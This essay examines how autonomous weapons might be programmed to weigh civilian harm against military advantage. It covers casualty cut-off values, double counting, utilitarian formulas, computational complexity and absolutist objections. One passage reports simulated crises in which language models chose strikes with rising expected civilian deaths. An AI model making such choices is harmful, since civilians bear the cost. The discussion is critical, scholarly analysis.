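A robot could act very differently under these two readings. Suppose reasonable officers would accept between 0.5 and 5 civilian deaths for each soldier saved, and an attack would save ten soldiers. Under Haque's rule, the robot could attack only if even the strictest officer would approve, so it could kill at most five civilians. On Dinstein's reading, it could attack unless even the most permissive officer would object, so it could kill up to 50. Haque's rule seems better to program, because it doesn't require agreement on a single rate and it protects civilians when people disagree. However, somebody still has to decide which officers are reasonable, and including one who would accept no civilian deaths would prevent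 every attack that might kill a civilian.

### Casualty cut-off values

For years the US military used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to ask a superior for approval. These requests could go as high as the defense secretary or the president. The reported values were 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, stresses that the NCV was an internal threshold and not a legal standard.

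Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told Defense Daily how the US military began setting limits on civilian casualties in advance. On October 7, 2001, a Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people around Omar might have been civilians, although Gersten was sure they were bodyguards, and Omar escaped. A few months later, US Central Command held a conference to set the limits. A commander with a limit of six could then fire in such a case even if all four people were civilians. On this account, the limits were first meant to settle arguments with lawyers, not to protect civilians.

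The limits later became stricter. During much of the Obama administration, the limit was zero for most targets, though Gersten says it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. David Deptula, a retired general, thinks zero went far beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods of Airwars thinks lower limits led to fewer civilian deaths. They may both be right, because Woods is talking about deaths from air strikes and Deptula about deaths from a longer war. The limits were also somewhat flexible. Gersten recalls that whenever he asked Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for permission to exceed them, Austin left the decision to him.

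The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, saying they were neither effective nor useful. In 2022 it launched a broader programme to reduce civilian harm that included mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force. According to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), the Pentagon's civilian protection center was cut from 40 staff to nine, scrapped a database of civilian harm and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that by August 2026 a partial restoration of the programme was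 possible.

A cut-off is easy to program, since the robot only has to compare two numbers, but easy to misuse. Officers used the old values to decide when to ask for approval. A robot that treated 30 as the number of civilians it was allowed to kill could kill 29 to destroy a truck. The Harvard experts similarly say that human commanders must still assess proportionality when an attack falls below the threshold.

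### Ten strikes or one operation

Programmers also have to decide which harm to compare with which advantage. Suppose an army plans ten strikes on rocket launchers. Each strike will probably kill six civilians, and together the strikes will save 50 soldiers. If the program counts all lives equally and credits each strike with a tenth of the advantage, it rejects every strike, because each would kill six people to save five. If it credits each strike with the advantage of the whole operation, it approves all ten, because each appears to kill six people to save 50. But it has then counted the same 50 soldiers ten times, and the ten strikes together will probably kill 60 civilians to save them.

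The way states define military advantage makes this mistake possible. When they joined Additional Protocol I, Britain, Germany and several other countries declared that military advantage means the advantage expected from the attack "considered as a whole", and not only from isolated parts of it. US doctrine, as quoted by Wright, allows commanders to weigh harm target by target but also "in an overall sense against campaign objectives". There is good reason to look at the whole attack, since a strike meant to draw defenders away from the main attack may achieve nothing by itself. But if the advantage is counted across the whole operation, the harm must be too. The comparison is then 60 deaths against 50, and the operation fails the proportionality test. The declarations mention only the advantage, so a programmer who encoded them literally could easily leave out the other 54 deaths.

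The result can also change partway through an operation. Suppose the strikes save the 50 soldiers only if they destroy all ten launchers, and the army begins because it underestimated the civilian deaths. After two strikes, 12 civilians are dead. The remaining eight strikes would kill 48 more to save 50 soldiers, so a program that counted only future harm would approve an operation that it should have rejected at the start. Continuing might be right, since stopping wouldn't bring anyone back, but an army that knew the program ignored past deaths could get almost any operation approved by starting it.

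A program that checks only an operation's totals can also miss a pointless strike. Suppose nine strikes kill two civilians each and together save all 50 soldiers, and a tenth kills 20 civilians and saves nobody. The operation passes because it kills 38 civilians to save 50 soldiers. A program should therefore check both the total and what each strike adds. Several robots would need to share a running count of deaths, which is difficult if they lose contact with each other. Somebody also has to decide where the operation ends. If it covers the whole war, the advantage could be victory, and almost any single strike would look proportionate compared with that.

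### Whether people weigh any better

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that human commanders also weigh civilian harm against military advantage badly. Zając accepts much of this criticism. Commanders tend to overestimate the advantage of attacks they favour and to value their own troops above enemy civilians, and the vagueness of the law lets them act on both biases. A pilot who wants a strike to go ahead may adjust the damage estimate, perhaps unconsciously, to get it below the limit. A program would have no such motive when comparing the estimate with the limit.

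This is a good reason not to demand perfect judgement from robots. It also suggests that software could improve one part of the process by preventing people from changing an estimate to suit themselves. But it doesn't show that a program can choose the limit. If a biased commander sets the limit, the robot will apply that bias in every attack. A fixed bias may be easier to find and correct than the varying biases of many pilots, but only if somebody compares the results with the estimates.

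Letting a program make its own judgement could introduce other biases. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, chose military actions. When they chose strikes on civilian or dual-use targets (such as power stations that also supply an army), the average expected number of civilian deaths rose from 16.5 early in the crises to 27.7 later on. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody had adapted them for military use, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that a machine without fear or anger can still choose strikes that would harm more civilians as a conflict goes on.

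It would also be hard to prove that a robot weighed harm better than a commander, because many cases have no agreed answer to compare their judgments with. Researchers could test both on clear cases, such as the fuel tanker in the city and the depot beside the farmer. A robot that made fewer mistakes on these would have an advantage over the commander, but the test wouldn't show whether the robot should bomb the soldiers on the bridge.

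## Why utilitarian calculation looks easiest to automate

Utilitarianism offers, in principle, a single unit for measuring both civilian harm and military advantage. A robot that could measure both in that unit could weigh them with a few lines of code, so people who want to program ethics often start with utilitarianism.

### One number for every option

For each action *a* open to the robot, a utilitarian program multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its value and adds up the results:

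EU(*a*) = P(*o*₁ | *a*) × V(*o*₁) + P(*o*₂ | *a*) × V(*o*₂) + …

EU stands for expected utility, P(*o*₁ | *a*) is the probability of the first outcome if the robot takes action *a*, and V(*o*₁) is that outcome's value. The program picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose a robot finds an unmanned rocket launcher on a timer beside a farmhouse, and each death has a value of −1. If the robot attacks now, there is a 50 percent chance that it kills a family of four at home, so the expected utility is −2. If it waits for the family to leave, there is a 10 percent chance that the rockets launch first and kill ten people, which gives −1. If it flies away, the chance that the rockets launch and kill ten people is 60 percent, which gives −6. Waiting has the highest expected utility, so the robot waits.

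Utilitarian calculation is attractive to a programmer because it reduces everything that matters to one quantity. The program can then rank every option, including waiting, which Arkin's collateral damage estimator left out. Rules can't conflict because there is only one. The formula is also familiar from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get the highest expected total reward. Software trained this way has beaten the best human Go players. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, notes that some researchers have proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical machines.

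Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, makes the case with self-driving cars. Consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, judges acts by their outcomes. A car with five people in it is about to be hit on a crowded motorway. Whether it brakes, accelerates or holds its course, it endangers the cars around it. But if a second car, with one occupant, drives off the road, the first can swerve into the empty lane. Della Foresta thinks the second car must leave the road, and that consequentialism always supplies an unambiguous right answer. But Kantian rules may conflict and leave the machine with no instruction.

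Della Foresta estimates that more than five people come to harm in each of the first two options and "at least one" in the third. The third option may not harm the fewest people, because "at least one" could mean six if the second car hits somebody as it leaves the road. The estimates also don't rank the first two options. The program gets an unambiguous answer only after somebody replaces these ranges with single numbers.

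Conflicts between rules are also easier to handle than Della Foresta suggests. Arkin's governor lets any prohibition override the orders, and the bell tower rules had an explicit order of priority. Somebody has to choose the priorities, just as somebody has to choose the values in a utilitarian sum.

Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* goes further, claiming that other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalise. (Preference utilitarianism counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasure.) But programmers have formalised Kant's test and the doctrine of double effect.

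### From Bentham's calculus to Jeremy

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham set out the procedure in 1789, long before there were computers to run it. His calculus scores a pleasure or pain on seven dimensions:

- intensity
- duration
- certainty
- propinquity, or how soon it comes
- fecundity, the chance that it leads to more of the same kind
- purity, the chance that it doesn't lead to the opposite kind
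- extent, the number of people it affects

An act is right if the pleasures outweigh the pains across everyone affected.

Some of these dimensions fit the formula easily. Certainty is the probability, and extent is covered by adding up the effects on each person. Fecundity and purity are harder to fit because they concern later effects, which the program may already have listed as outcomes. If an injury leads to years of depression, a program that lists the depression and also raises the injury's score for fecundity counts the same suffering twice. According to Winter, Bentham didn't think anyone could apply the calculus with mathematical precision to every judgement.

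Later philosophers were more hopeful. Bellaby reports that James Moor, an American philosopher of computing, called the utilitarian framework "computable" because it measures an act by the amounts of pleasure and pain it produces, using Bentham's seven dimensions. Susan Anderson calls it "moral arithmetic", a phrase that goes back to Bentham.

In *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (2011), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson say their early work established that a program could compute the right act in a dilemma using hedonistic act utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and displeasure. They described the program in 2005 with Chris Armen and named it Jeremy, after Bentham. The user entered the possible actions and the people each would affect. The user also estimated roughly how much pleasure or displeasure each person would feel and how likely this was, and the program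 did the multiplication and addition.

Jeremy confirmed that the arithmetic is easy to program. But the user still supplied the forecasts and the values, and a weapon out of contact with its operators has no one to supply them. The Andersons soon moved on to the system of prima facie duties that they used in health care.

### Winter's calculus for weapons

In 2018 Winter proposed adapting Bentham's calculus for autonomous weapons. He argues that proportionality "simply is a utilitarian principle", so lawyers don't need to defend utilitarianism before using its methods. The law weighs military gain against harm, much as Bentham weighs pleasure against pain.

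Winter starts from the example of self-driving cars. A German expert commission allowed carmakers to program cars to reduce the number of people injured. But it thought choices between one life and another were too difficult for general rules, and wanted the car to hand control back to the driver in those cases. A weapon can't always hand control back to a person, because there may be no time or the enemy may be jamming its signals. Winter concludes that people must settle the values before the weapon is deployed.

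They would do so in three stages. First, they would list the gains and harms that count, including everything by default. Harm could cover toxic air from burning buildings and perhaps the psychological effects of seeing an attack's aftermath. Second, they would set the context. Winter accepts that states may count the advantage of a whole operation if they count its harm just as broadly, including long-term damage to civilians' physical and mental health. Third, they would quantify the gains and harms using Bentham's dimensions, measuring gain in lives saved and injuries prevented.

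Suppose a strike on a fuel depot has a 60 percent chance of saving ten soldiers, an expected gain of 6 lives. It will kill two civilians and leave 30 others with lasting lung damage. If each case of lung damage counts as a twentieth of a death, the harm is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and the strike passes. At a fifth of a death per case, the harm is 2 + 6 = 8 and it fails. Winter points out that governments already put figures on life, such as the $9.6 million that the US Department of Transportation used in 2016. But officials use that figure to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks to many people, and it doesn't establish how to weigh civilians' lung damage against soldiers' lives.

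Winter sees an advantage in fixing the numbers beforehand. Lawyers, officers and ethicists could discuss them calmly, governments could publish them, and states could agree to give extra weight to civilian harm. These benefits are real, and they don't depend on proportionality being utilitarian. Winter also says that quantification replaces an individual's subjective judgement with something more objective. It would make the judgement more consistent, but a committee choosing between a twentieth and a fifth would still be making a judgement.

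The bigger problem for a utilitarian approach is that the law forbids attackers to aim at civilians, however much good it would do. This rule, known as distinction, applies before proportionality is considered. Winter leaves distinction for another article, but says that killing civilians brings no military advantage, so the calculus can't count it as a gain. This protects the enemy commander's relatives, even though their deaths would have prevented a bombardment. But the exclusion is a rule added from outside the calculus, and it is hard to reconcile with the default of including every gain. A weapon built this way would calculate only within limits set by duties, much as Arkin's governor does.

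Even within those limits, the legal test is whether the expected harm is excessive, and a strike can fail that test with a positive total. A strike that kills nine civilians to save ten soldiers has a total of +1, but an officer could reasonably think nine deaths excessive for that gain. If states gave each civilian death a weight of three, the total would be 10 − 27 = −17 and the strike would be ruled out. The total would then match the officer's judgment, but only because someone chose a weight that produces that result.

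Another difference is that a utilitarian counts an enemy soldier's death as a loss, like any other death, whereas the law's proportionality rule covers only harm to civilians and civilian objects. In Wright's example of the 35 soldiers blocking a bridge, a utilitarian program would start by counting 35 deaths as harm. It would also have to take into account which side was in the right, since an aggressor's victory may make the world worse, but the law lets both sides count their military advantage in the same way. Winter is right that a weapon would need some way to weigh consequences, because proportionality requires it, but the rule covers only some consequences and has a narrower purpose than Bentham's.

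### What the program needs to know

The formula needs a list of outcomes, with a probability and a value for each. In the rocket launcher case, the robot waited because there was only a 10 percent chance that the rockets would launch first. If the chance were 30 percent, waiting would score −3 and the robot would attack, with an even chance of killing the family. A small error in the forecast can change the decision, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

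The list of outcomes also has no natural end, and the formula doesn't determine where to stop counting. Suppose a strike saves 20 soldiers but causes the 30-day power cut from the earlier example, which kills two people a day. A program that stops counting after four days gets 20 − 8 = 12 and attacks. One that stops after ten days gets zero, and one that counts all 30 days gets −40. Counting further would bring in the strike's effects on the course of the war, and then on the peace.

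Programmers often deal with this by discounting, or giving less weight to later effects. If the weight falls by 10 percent a year, a death 20 years from now counts as about 0.12 of a death today, compared with about 0.82 if it falls by 1 percent a year. Discounting lets a program stop once the remaining effects are too small to matter, but choosing the rate is another moral choice. At 10 percent, the long-term illnesses that Winter wants to include would hardly count.

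Della Foresta thinks critics exaggerate how much a consequentialist machine would have to know, because it only has to do at least as well as human beings, who are also far from omniscient. Della Foresta adds that the machine could use shortcuts, such as ignoring distant effects or considering only the benefits to a local community. The comparison with humans is fair, and resembles Arkin's argument that robots need only do better than soldiers. The shortcuts are more worrying in a weapon. A program that considered only the robot's own unit would ignore the people most likely to be harmed, and one that considered only the nearest village would ignore the soldiers whom the attack would save.

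### How quickly the calculation grows

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the problem. Stenseke applies it to moral theories. He first supposes that a program can consult an "oracle" that gives the value of any action's outcome. Choosing the best action is then easy. With 1,000 possible actions, the program consults the oracle 1,000 times and picks the action with the highest value.

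But robots carry out plans of several actions, and the value of a plan isn't always the sum of the values of its actions. Order can matter too, since warning a village before a strike is very different from warning it afterwards. The table shows how many plans the program would have to compare if it could use each action at most once.

| Possible actions | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
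|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 210 years to get through the last entry. Real planning software often works well because it can discard most plans early instead of checking every one. But it may then miss the best plan, unless the problem's structure lets it prove that the discarded plans were worse.

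Without an oracle, the program must also work out the probabilities. A common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. If the causes form a chain, as when a bomb breaks a bridge and this delays a convoy, the calculation is quick even when the chain is long. It becomes much harder when many causes and effects interact, as when a power cut affects hospitals, water pumps and telephones that also depend on each other. Finding exact probabilities in networks of any shape is "NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every case without the computing time rising extremely fast as the network grows. Most researchers believe that no such method exists.

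Approximating the probabilities doesn't remove the problem, because guaranteeing a good approximation for every network is also NP-hard. Stenseke mentions a method that works quickly if the network contains no probabilities close to zero. But on a battlefield, probabilities close to zero may matter most, such as the small chance that a building listed as a barracks is now a school.

When a robot sees only part of its surroundings and has to plan over an unlimited future, finding the best plan is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it in every case, however fast the computer. If the robot plans only a fixed time ahead, the problem is solvable in principle but still very hard in general.

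Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. That seems right if "perfect" means always finding the best act, but it is a weak objection to robots, since people can't do this either. The results are a stronger objection to the claim that utilitarianism is easy to automate. A program that finds an acceptable plan in time may be useful, but its programmers need some way to tell how far that plan falls short of the best one.

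### Whether rules are any easier

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) compares ethical principles by how hard it is to check whether each one permits a finished plan. People supply the moral values of actions and outcomes beforehand.

| Principle | What the program has to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Whether any action in the plan has a bad label | Grows in step with the plan's length |
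| Do no harm | Whether skipping some of the actions would have avoided a harm | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Among other things, whether a harm was a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarianism | Whether any other plan would lead to a better result | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimov's first law | Whether any other plan would have avoided a harm | PSPACE-complete |

For a co-NP-complete problem, a program can quickly confirm a violation once it finds one, but no one knows a quick way to rule out violations in every case. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems are even harder.

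A plan with 20 actions needs only 20 checks under deontology. Under the do-no-harm principle, the program must test whether skipping some of the actions would prevent the harm, and there are about a million combinations to try. If two missiles hit a bridge and either would have destroyed it, skipping one changes nothing, so the program must also try skipping both. Utilitarianism requires searching other plans, because a plan that saves 50 people is still wrong if another would have saved 51.

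These results contradict the idea that utilitarianism is the easiest theory to compute, but they don't show that rules are always easier. Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second part makes this rule as hard to check as utilitarianism, because the robot has to look for every way it could have helped. In this comparison, the difficulty of checking a principle depends on how many alternatives the program has to consider.

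Deontology also looks easy here partly because somebody has already labelled every action. In the study's version of the trolley problem, pushing a man off a bridge has a preset value of −1. A weapon's list might contain "fire at vehicle", but whether that deserves a bad label depends on who is inside. Stenseke makes a similar point about rules of the form "in situation X, do Y". They take almost no time to run, provided the machine can recognise X and Y is right in every case of X. He thinks the common claim that deontology is less complex is false in many cases. One version of the Golden Rule, for example, requires checking whether an action suits everyone else's preferences. With two possible actions and eight billion people who have five preferences each, that takes 80 billion steps. A computer can manage that, but nobody knows all those preferences.

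Researchers disagree about which ethical theories are easiest to compute. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, by Stenseke and Balkenius, cites a 2005 analysis which found that both consequentialism and deontology need exponential time in the worst case, whereas Lindner and colleagues found deontology easy. Each result depends on how the researchers turned the theories into code.

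A programmer might combine the two approaches by calculating once and storing the answer as a rule. Stenseke and Balkenius tried this in a simulation with ten situations, where each possible action had a random value between −40 and +40. One program tried every action, then compared all the results each time it had to choose. A second did the same but saved the best action as a rule for next time. Both ended up making the best choices, but the second used a twentieth of the computing resources. A third program took the first action that was good enough. It was also fast but got worse results.

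The saving is impressive, but the programs learned each action's value by trying it, which is acceptable only if no action is disastrous. A weapon can't bomb a house to find out how bad that would be, so it would have to learn in a simulator, and its stored rules would be only as good as the simulator's forecasts. The situations in the experiment also never changed, but a rule learned for an empty farmhouse becomes dangerous when a family moves in.

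A weapon's program can easily do the part of utilitarianism that involves adding up numbers and choosing between a few listed actions. Searching through plans and forecasting their effects is hard, though better software and data can help. A faster computer wouldn't settle which values to use, what discount rate to apply or when to stop counting effects. Rule-based programs need less calculation than utilitarian ones, but they have to classify more. For example, a program that follows the law has to determine whether the driver of an ammunition truck is taking a direct part in hostilities. A purely utilitarian program can skip that question, but it has to predict how many people the ammunition will kill, how many it will save, and what will happen if the truck never arrives.

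## How utilitarian calculation can justify mass harm

A utilitarian program has no limit on how many people it may kill, because it evaluates an attack only by its total benefit and harm. It could approve an attack that killed 100,000 civilians if it predicted that the attack would save 100,001 other people. It also treats no action as wrong in itself, so it could kill people deliberately as a means to the benefit, as in the case of the enemy commander's relatives. The benefit is only a forecast, and the program multiplies its size by its probability, so a large enough predicted benefit outweighs any number of deaths, even if it is unlikely.

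Many utilitarians would accept most of this. They would say that refusing would be worse if 100,001 lives really depended on the attack. But this argument doesn't help when the forecast is wrong, because the program acts on the predicted benefit and can kill people for a benefit that never occurs.

The argument is older than military robots. Elizabeth Anscombe and Thomas Nagel, who helped develop it, were writing about bombers and nuclear weapons. Barnes, in *Jus in Bello and the Sophisticated Utilitarian*, reports that critics often blame utilitarian calculation without moral constraints for deliberate attacks on civilians.

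Supporters of autonomous weapons also use utilitarian reasoning. Simpson and Müller (2015) note in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that these supporters, including Arkin, have usually argued that fewer people would die. This argument supports deploying robots, but it doesn't commit Arkin to letting a robot add up lives for itself. Just war theory doesn't treat total welfare as decisive, so Simpson and Müller instead defend the weapons on the ground that they redistribute risk fairly.

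### Forty deaths, then 20,000

Suppose a robot can destroy an enemy headquarters, but the strike will kill 40 civilians in the flats next door. The program estimates that the strike will raise the chance of ending the war by one percentage point, and that ending the war would save 10,000 lives. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 lives. Subtracting the 40 deaths leaves a net gain of 60 lives, so the robot attacks.

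If the true increase is only 0.1 percentage points, the strike saves an expected 10 lives, for a net loss of 30. It breaks even at 0.4 percentage points. It is hard to imagine evidence that would let an intelligence agency, let alone a drone, tell whether the true increase was above or below that.

Suppose 500 robots with the same software make similar strikes at about the same time, killing 20,000 civilians. If each program reports a net gain of 60 lives, the reported gains add up to 30,000 lives, although ending the war would save only 10,000. This is the same double counting as in the strikes on the rocket launchers. If each strike has a separate 0.1 percent chance of ending the war, the 500 strikes together have a 39 percent chance. They would then save about 3,900 lives on average, about 16,000 fewer than they take.

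The result is bad even if the original estimate was right. With a 1 percent chance each, the 500 strikes would almost certainly end the war, but they would kill 20,000 people to save fewer than 10,000. A program that planned for the whole fleet would stop at 92 strikes, because each further strike would kill 40 people and save fewer than 40 on average. A utilitarian could fairly say that the double counting is an error in arithmetic, not in the theory, but each robot's arithmetic looks correct on its own.

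Human commanders also exaggerate what their attacks will achieve, but 500 commanders would probably make different mistakes, and some would hold back. But different mistakes wouldn't cancel out completely. Suppose a program considers 1,000 strikes, each with a true benefit of 0.1 of a percentage point, and its estimates are too high as often as they are too low. It attacks only when the estimate is above 0.4. If 5 percent of the estimates are above 0.4, it makes 50 strikes, all of them wrong, and kills 2,000 civilians. The estimates that are too low don't offset these deaths, because the program would have been right to hold fire in those cases anyway.

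Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons with drugs. One patient who hallucinates after taking the malaria drug mefloquine doesn't show that the drug is unsafe. Regulators need to know how many other patients hallucinate, so they license drugs by type, after deciding how often each may fail. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability a "tolerance level" and want governments to regulate killer robots in a similar way. Such regulation could catch software that misidentifies too many civilians. It would be much less useful against the error in the headquarters example. That error can't be counted the way hallucinations can, because a war ends only once and nobody could work out afterwards how much each strike had contributed.

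### Anscombe and Nagel on what nobody may do

In 1956 Oxford University decided to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, Anscombe (1956) explained her opposition, arguing that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. By "innocent" she meant people who are not doing harm, whatever their opinions. A farmer whose wheat may feed the troops is innocent, but a conscript who hates the war is not. She accepted that a careful attack on a munitions factory may kill civilians without being murder.

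Anscombe agreed that the atomic bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, given the conditions at the time. But she blamed the Allies for those conditions. They would have had to invade Japan only because they insisted on unconditional surrender, and Truman knew that Japan had twice tried to negotiate. So the calculation compared the bombs with an invasion and left out a negotiated peace. A robot's program would have the same limitation, since it ranks only the actions on its list and pursues a goal set by its orders.

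In a 1971 article quoted in the Mises Institute's *A Clash about Morality in Wartime*, the British utilitarian R. M. Hare held that Truman was to blame only if he could have discovered a less harmful way to end the war. Hare mocked people who would rather keep themselves "unspotted" by following moral principles of no more than about twelve words. He and Anscombe agreed that overlooking an alternative could make the decision wrong, but disagreed about whether bombing a city should be an option at all. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have sided with Anscombe about Hiroshima. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, for example, applauded her case, according to History News Network.

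*War and Massacre* (Nagel, 1972), published during the Vietnam War, defended a similar position called absolutism. An absolutist may pursue the best results, but not through murder or torture. Nagel thought that once officials start to calculate whether a massacre is worthwhile, they can always justify it by appealing to the future of freedom or peace. He wrote that absolutist intuitions are often the only barrier before "the abyss of utilitarian apologetics for large-scale ...".

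Nagel explains that violence must be directed at whatever makes its target an enemy. If a soldier is throwing grenades at you, you may shoot him, but you may not machine-gun his wife and children nearby to distract him. Nagel calls the second act Hiroshima on a smaller scale. He also suggests asking whether you could justify the act to the victim. You can tell a drowning man that you have to leave him to save several others, but you can't tell the people of Hiroshima that you have to burn them to give their government a reason to surrender. A utilitarian would reply that a reasonable victim ought to accept any justification that is good enough for everyone else. Nagel admits that his suggestion needs more work.

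According to Nagel, an absolutist must not commit murder, even to prevent other murders. If a programmer encoded this rule as a penalty of a million points per murder, the program would still commit one murder to prevent two, because that halves the penalty. To encode absolutism, the programmer has to remove murder from the options before scoring the rest, as Arkin's governor does with attacks that break a prohibition.

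Nagel didn't think absolutism could settle every case. He thought a country facing annihilation or enslavement may have no course of action free of guilt. A program can't leave such a case unresolved, as a philosopher can, because it has to return some answer, even if the answer is to do nothing.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, allows an exception to the ban on killing civilians. In a "supreme emergency", a government may override their rights if it faces an imminent disaster on the scale of a Nazi victory and has no other way to fight. His example is Britain between 1940 and 1942. Its bombers could fly effectively only at night and couldn't aim at anything smaller than a fairly large city. A 1941 study found that of the aircraft that reached their targets, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Britain therefore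 had to choose between bombing cities and having almost no offensive against Germany.

The bombing killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. Walzer thinks most of these deaths came after the emergency had passed. By July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Soviet and American strength had opened up other ways to win, but the raids went on until 1945. Officials such as Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, now defended them by arguing that a shorter war would kill fewer people.

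Britain's bombing of German cities shows how a doubtful forecast can have enormous consequences. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought bombing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943, though other scientists attacked his calculations at the time. Walzer reports that many experts now think the war might have ended sooner if the bombers had concentrated on targets such as oil refineries. He writes that to kill 278,966 civilians to prevent an unknown but probably larger number of deaths is "a fantastic, godlike, frightening, and horrendous act". He invented the precise figure to show how strange the reasoning was.

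Walzer's own exception has a similar weakness. He describes the choice as a wager of a definite crime against an "immeasurable" evil. If the evil is immeasurable, it is hard to see how any number of civilian deaths could be too many. His conditions would exclude nearly every real war, but governments tend to believe that their own war is the exception. A supreme emergency clause would also be useless to a robot, because it could not determine from its sensors that a nation is about to perish, even if it might detect an approaching tank.

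### Utilitarians who want firm rules

Act utilitarians judge each act by its own consequences. Rule utilitarians judge acts by the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally followed them. A rule utilitarian can therefore condemn the headquarters strike without disputing the program's estimate, because if people generally followed a rule that allowed strikes on such thin evidence, the strikes would kill many more people than they saved.

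On this view, civilians must not be attacked because a rule protecting them makes wars less destructive. Critics answer that people have a right not to be killed, whatever the rule achieves. The philosopher Igor Primoratz describes this disagreement. Lichtenberg's *War, Innocence, and the Doctrine of Double Effect* attributes to George Mavrodes the related view that the line between soldiers and civilians is a practical device for limiting carnage.

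Walzer doubts that utilitarians can produce the rules of war. He discusses the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who would forbid harm that doesn't materially help to win the war, or that helps only slightly compared with the damage. This would have prevented a lot of pointless killing, but Walzer thinks an officer who calls an attack useful will nearly always get his way. He argues that beyond such minimal limits utilitarianism "lacks creative power", because it can only endorse the accepted rules or recommend overriding them. William Shaw replies that utilitarianism strongly endorses the existing rules of war and gives them their most plausible basis. Walzer's criticism isn't very damaging for a programmer, since a robot doesn't have to invent rules that already exist.

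The American philosopher Richard Brandt gave the best-known utilitarian defence of the rules of war in *Utilitarianism and the rules of war* (1972). According to Philosoblog's *Brandt, Utilitarianism, and the Rules of War* (2008), he asks what rules rational, impartial people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the war. He thinks they would choose the rules that maximise everyone's expected welfare, as long as each country can still use enough force to defeat its enemy. Philosoblog objects that John Rawls, who made this kind of thought experiment famous, thought people would try to avoid the worst outcome for themselves. Impartial people might also refuse to treat a few people terribly for the benefit of the rest.

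In a talk at West Point, published in *The Proceedings of the War and Morality Symposium* (Rains and McRee, 1980), Brandt argued that officers need simple, clear rules because a commander in combat can't be expected to estimate long-run consequences and weight each by its probability. As an example, he cited a rule from a US Army manual against using a nuclear weapon that would cause more than 5 percent civilian casualties, except in a great emergency. He didn't endorse the figure or specify what it was a percentage of. If it meant 5 percent of the civilians nearby, the rule would set no fixed limit on the number of casualties, allowing 50 in a village of 1,000 people and 5,000 in a city of 100,000.

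At the same event, Nagel replied to Brandt, who would allow tactical nuclear weapons only if the values at stake were great enough and no other defence would work. Nagel objected that both sides in a war usually believe this about their own cause, so each can set the stakes "arbitrarily high". He also asked why a utilitarian who thought civilisation was at stake would stop at 5 percent. Brandt could answer that officers free to exceed the limit would do so too often. That is a good answer for officers, but it doesn't apply to the government that writes the rule and decides what counts as an emergency.

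Hare (1972), in *Rules of war and moral reasoning*, divides moral thinking into two levels. At the first, people should learn general principles and stick to them in ordinary life. At the second, they should reason more carefully and specifically to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. His joke about twelve-word principles is therefore a little unfair, since his own theory gives people good reason to follow short ones.

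Barnes, a philosopher and US Army officer, applies a similar idea to commanders. His "sophisticated utilitarian" commander wants the best results overall, but is so committed to distinction and proportionality that she keeps to them even when she knows that breaking them would do slightly more good. In one of his cases, she refuses to let her soldiers torture a prisoner to find a bomb that will otherwise kill four of them and ten children. Barnes contrasts this with a hidden nuclear bomb that would kill a million people in Denver, an extreme case in which she might set her principles aside.

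Humanitarian law partly resembles utilitarian calculation. *The pseudo kindness of wartime lawbreakers* argues that the law aims to reduce the total harm of war, but that its unqualified rules settle in advance what soldiers may do. A soldier can't excuse breaking one of these rules by arguing that the result was more humane.

### Whether such a program is still easy to write

A robot that followed rule utilitarianism wouldn't need to calculate the consequences of each attack. People would do that when they chose the rules, and could take months to check their work. The robot's program would then look much like Arkin's governor, and would likewise need to establish who is a civilian and which building is a hospital. Firm rules make utilitarianism safer, but they remove the single formula for every decision, which is what attracted programmers to the theory.

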